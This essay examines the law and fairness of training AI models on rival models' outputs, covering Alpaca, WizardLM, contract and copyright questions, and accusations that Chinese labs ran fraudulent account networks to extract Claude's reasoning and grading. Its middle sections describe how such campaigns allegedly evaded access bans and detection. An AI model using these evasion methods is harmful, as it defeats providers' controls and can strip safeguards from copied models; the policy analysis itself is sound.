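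It is unsettled whether copyright law would block a provider's contract claim against someone who trained on its outputs. In X's case against Bright Data, Bright Data had collected posts that anyone could see, whereas a distiller uses an account and the provider's computers to produce new text. A provider could therefore argue that it is setting conditions for a service, not claiming control over existing writing. The judge also distinguished standard website terms from contracts negotiated between two experienced companies, so a ban in a negotiated contract might hold. No court has directly decided whether machine-written text falls within the area where copyright law blocks state-law claims.

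Even a provider that won in court might gain little. It can close the account, but a court would award damages only for losses it can show, and OpenAI would have to separate sales lost to distillation from sales lost for other reasons. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction in court. They suggest that AI companies may avoid such cases because a victory would also help websites enforce terms that forbid collecting text for AI training. Providers can also change their models' outputs to make them less useful for training, but Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, found that most such defences hardly reduced what a student model learned.

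Other laws seem no more useful against an ordinary customer. Trade secret law lets people study a product to work out how it functions. The main US hacking law covers people who enter parts of a system that are closed to them. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, it has not covered people who only break the rules for using parts they may enter. That limit protects only people with lawful access, so a company that opened accounts under false identities, or disguised its location to get past a block, would be in a weaker position than Alpaca's team.

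### People who never accepted the terms

OpenAI's terms of use are a contract, so unlike copyright, they bind only people who agreed to them. Vicuna's team used conversations that other people had posted on ShareGPT, and anyone can download the Alpaca data without opening an OpenAI account. If developers who use such text never agreed to OpenAI's terms for it, OpenAI has no contract to enforce against them.

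The provider might have a claim against the person who collected the outputs, especially if that person was helping a developer get around the ban. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such a claim would succeed in many cases, because providers generally let users share their outputs. The person who collected the outputs may also be an individual who could not pay meaningful damages.

This gap is practical as well as legal. Martindale (2026) writes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct collection may be simple enough to stop, but that the purchase of other people's conversations is much harder to stop.

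### The accusations against Chinese companies

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model produced outputs that resembled those of OpenAI's o1, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on outputs from OpenAI's models. Melissa Holyoak, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, called this unfair competition.

A resemblance between outputs is weak evidence of deliberate copying. ChatGPT's answers are all over the web, so a model can pick up their style there. In the published version of their R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that they had not deliberately included OpenAI's outputs in the base model's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages they collected contained many of them. This statement concerned pretraining and did not cover everything DeepSeek did afterwards.

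OpenAI made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when it told a US House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected outputs, according to Just Security.

On 23 February, Anthropic published its own accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign between 22 April and 5 June. The table combines Anthropic's figures with later ones from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by SCSP, a US policy organization.

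| Company | Exchanges, at least | Compared with Alpaca's 52,002 records | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 3 times as many | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 65 times | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 250 times | Coding agents and tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 550 times | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

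Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. It says resellers got around this restriction by spreading requests over large networks of accounts and replacing any account that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic saw variations of the same prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, though a single request might look ordinary.

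Some of these prompts resemble the methods behind Alpaca and WizardLM. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce step-by-step training text. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, and asked it to write versions of politically sensitive questions that would satisfy Chinese censors.

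Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity was consistent with its published product plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

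These details make the accusation much stronger than one based on similar outputs. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and its post doesn't include the account records that outsiders would need to check the claims. SCSP, which supports stronger action, describes the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

In its post, Anthropic accused the companies of violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported this as an accusation of violating "corporate law", but these are Anthropic's own rules, and breaking them does not necessarily mean breaking a law.

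#### The US agencies and the Chinese replies

On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*. The agencies' advisory adds weight to the accusations in Anthropic's post, although both may rest partly on the same evidence from US companies.

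Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with US officials in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). That description is accurate, but it doesn't address the accusation about fraudulent accounts. In September, according to Martindale, China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

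ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly chose a different policy. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, cites a report in The Information that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, had forbidden researchers to distill competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. Stan describes ByteDance as the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic has not accused of distillation. Several smaller companies that Anthropic did accuse have since overtaken ByteDance. This is consistent with distillation helping a lot, but it is a single case, and the companies also differ in their researchers, computing power and priorities.

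### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Sixteen million exchanges is more than 300 times the number of records in Alpaca's dataset, but exchanges and records are different units. Alpaca's program generated records in batches and may have needed only about 3,300 requests, while WizardLM's needed 624,000. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are about a quarter of WizardLM's total.

WizardLM's main model used 70,000 training records, or about one for every nine requests. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would produce about 1.8 million records. The true number could be far higher or lower. An agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, and a developer may discard most of the results.

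The count also doesn't show:

- how many exchanges the companies used for training, since resellers mixed their traffic with unrelated customers' requests;
- how long or varied the answers were;
- how many exchanges graded other models' work and so gave a student no text to imitate;
- how much better the resulting models became.

The amount of data is a poor guide to the last point, which matters most to the dispute. Training on about 10,000 of Alpaca's records worked roughly as well as training on all 52,000, whereas reasoning models have gained from over a million examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 alleged exchanges could have been valuable if they supplied good grades for reinforcement learning, though they are far fewer than the 800,000 samples from its own model that DeepSeek used to train its smaller R1 student models.

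SCSP measured the overall gap between US and Chinese models with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest of the four, took place in 2026, so it cannot explain the earlier narrowing. Earlier distillation might have contributed, but SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores cannot separate its effect from China's own engineering progress.

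An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrower gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

### Whether the practice is fair

AI companies mainly object to free-riding. OpenAI paid people to write and rank answers, and Alpaca's team got much of the benefit for under $500 in API fees. Anthropic argues that competitors can acquire abilities this way for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. If everyone could do this right after a release, companies would have less reason to pay for the original work.

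This argument is weaker if the student model learns its teacher's style but not its knowledge, because cheap imitation is then a smaller threat, and stronger if the student learns to reason. Copying is also a normal part of competition where no patent or copyright applies. Henderson and Lemley object that contractual bans let companies create something like ownership over text that the law has left free for everyone.

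Anthropic is concerned that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so their users could get help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. This risk is real, since a dataset of coding tasks would contain few refusals for a student model to learn from. But it also applies to authorized distillation, because a company can add or omit safety training whether or not it has permission to distill.

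Anthropic also argues that foreign labs can pass these abilities on to armies, intelligence services and surveillance agencies. It believes distillation undermines US export controls on advanced chips by giving Chinese companies another way to catch up, though large-scale distillation still requires such chips. On this view, the success of Chinese models doesn't show that the controls have failed. The argument depends on Anthropic's claim that Chinese progress relies "in significant part" on US models, but Anthropic doesn't measure that reliance in its post.

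Defenders of distillation point out how common it is. Anthropic itself calls it legitimate and widely used, but its example is companies distilling their own models, which is no precedent for using a competitor's. Alpaca and WizardLM are closer precedents, as is GPT4All, an openly released model trained on ChatGPT's outputs that Henderson and Lemley mention. They also cite a news report that a prominent researcher left Google over its use of ChatGPT data, although Google denied training its chatbot Bard on such data. A common practice can still be unfair, but it is hard to justify calling it theft only when a Chinese company does it.

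A stronger objection is that the AI companies built their models from other people's writing. They defend this as fair use, even though some of the websites they collected text from forbade it. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson’s “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions”* (2025) quotes Lemley and Henderson as seeing "a certain hypocrisy" in the companies then trying to stop others from doing the same.

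The companies could reply that their customers agreed to a contract, whereas the companies never made one with most writers. But some websites' terms are also written to bind anyone who collects their text, so the difference is partly how clearly each party agreed. The charge of hypocrisy is a good reason to doubt that AI companies should control how others use their models' outputs, but it doesn't justify opening thousands of accounts under false identities.

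Another argument for permitting this training is that it supports open research. Taori and colleagues argued that shared data, models and code would let academics run controlled experiments. Much of the research on answer quality, difficulty and variety in instruction data used either Alpaca's records or other text from OpenAI's models. A strict ban on such training would have made that research much harder.

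This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Researchers can now choose teachers such as Llama 3.1, whose developer permits distillation, and a WizardLM trained on text from an open Llama 2 model performed only slightly worse than the original. But researchers still need outputs from commercial models to study distillation from those models or to check the companies' claims about it. An exemption for research would protect this work without allowing a competitor to collect millions of answers.

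SCSP distinguishes acceptable from unacceptable distillation by whether it was authorized. It accepts distillation as a standard technique but objects to copying a competitor's abilities through deception or by getting around access controls. By this standard, Alpaca's team, which used the API as an ordinary customer, did something quite different from what Anthropic alleges. But a provider can refuse permission for any reason, including to protect itself from competition, so the standard doesn't settle which refusals the law should support.

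### Government action by December 2026

Distillation itself was still not illegal in the United States as of Reuters's November 2026 report. The government had relied mainly on warnings and existing powers. Stan reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in July that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or addition to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organizations. The warning followed Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba.

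The government could impose such sanctions whether or not OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms are enforceable, since it would be using its own powers. The sanctions could also affect companies that no court has found to have broken a contract. They would not clarify whether a US university or startup may train a model on ChatGPT's answers.

The latest US measures concerned computing power, not the use of model outputs. Since 19 November, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*. In early December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. Chip controls can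 raise the cost of training a large student model but would hardly affect a project of Alpaca's size.

Legal scholars have proposed more direct solutions. Henderson and Lemley want legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and restrict those by statute, rather than leave that to each company's terms. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses making problematic terms void and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Either approach could give developers a clearer answer than Alpaca's team had in 2023, when it accepted OpenAI's terms as written.
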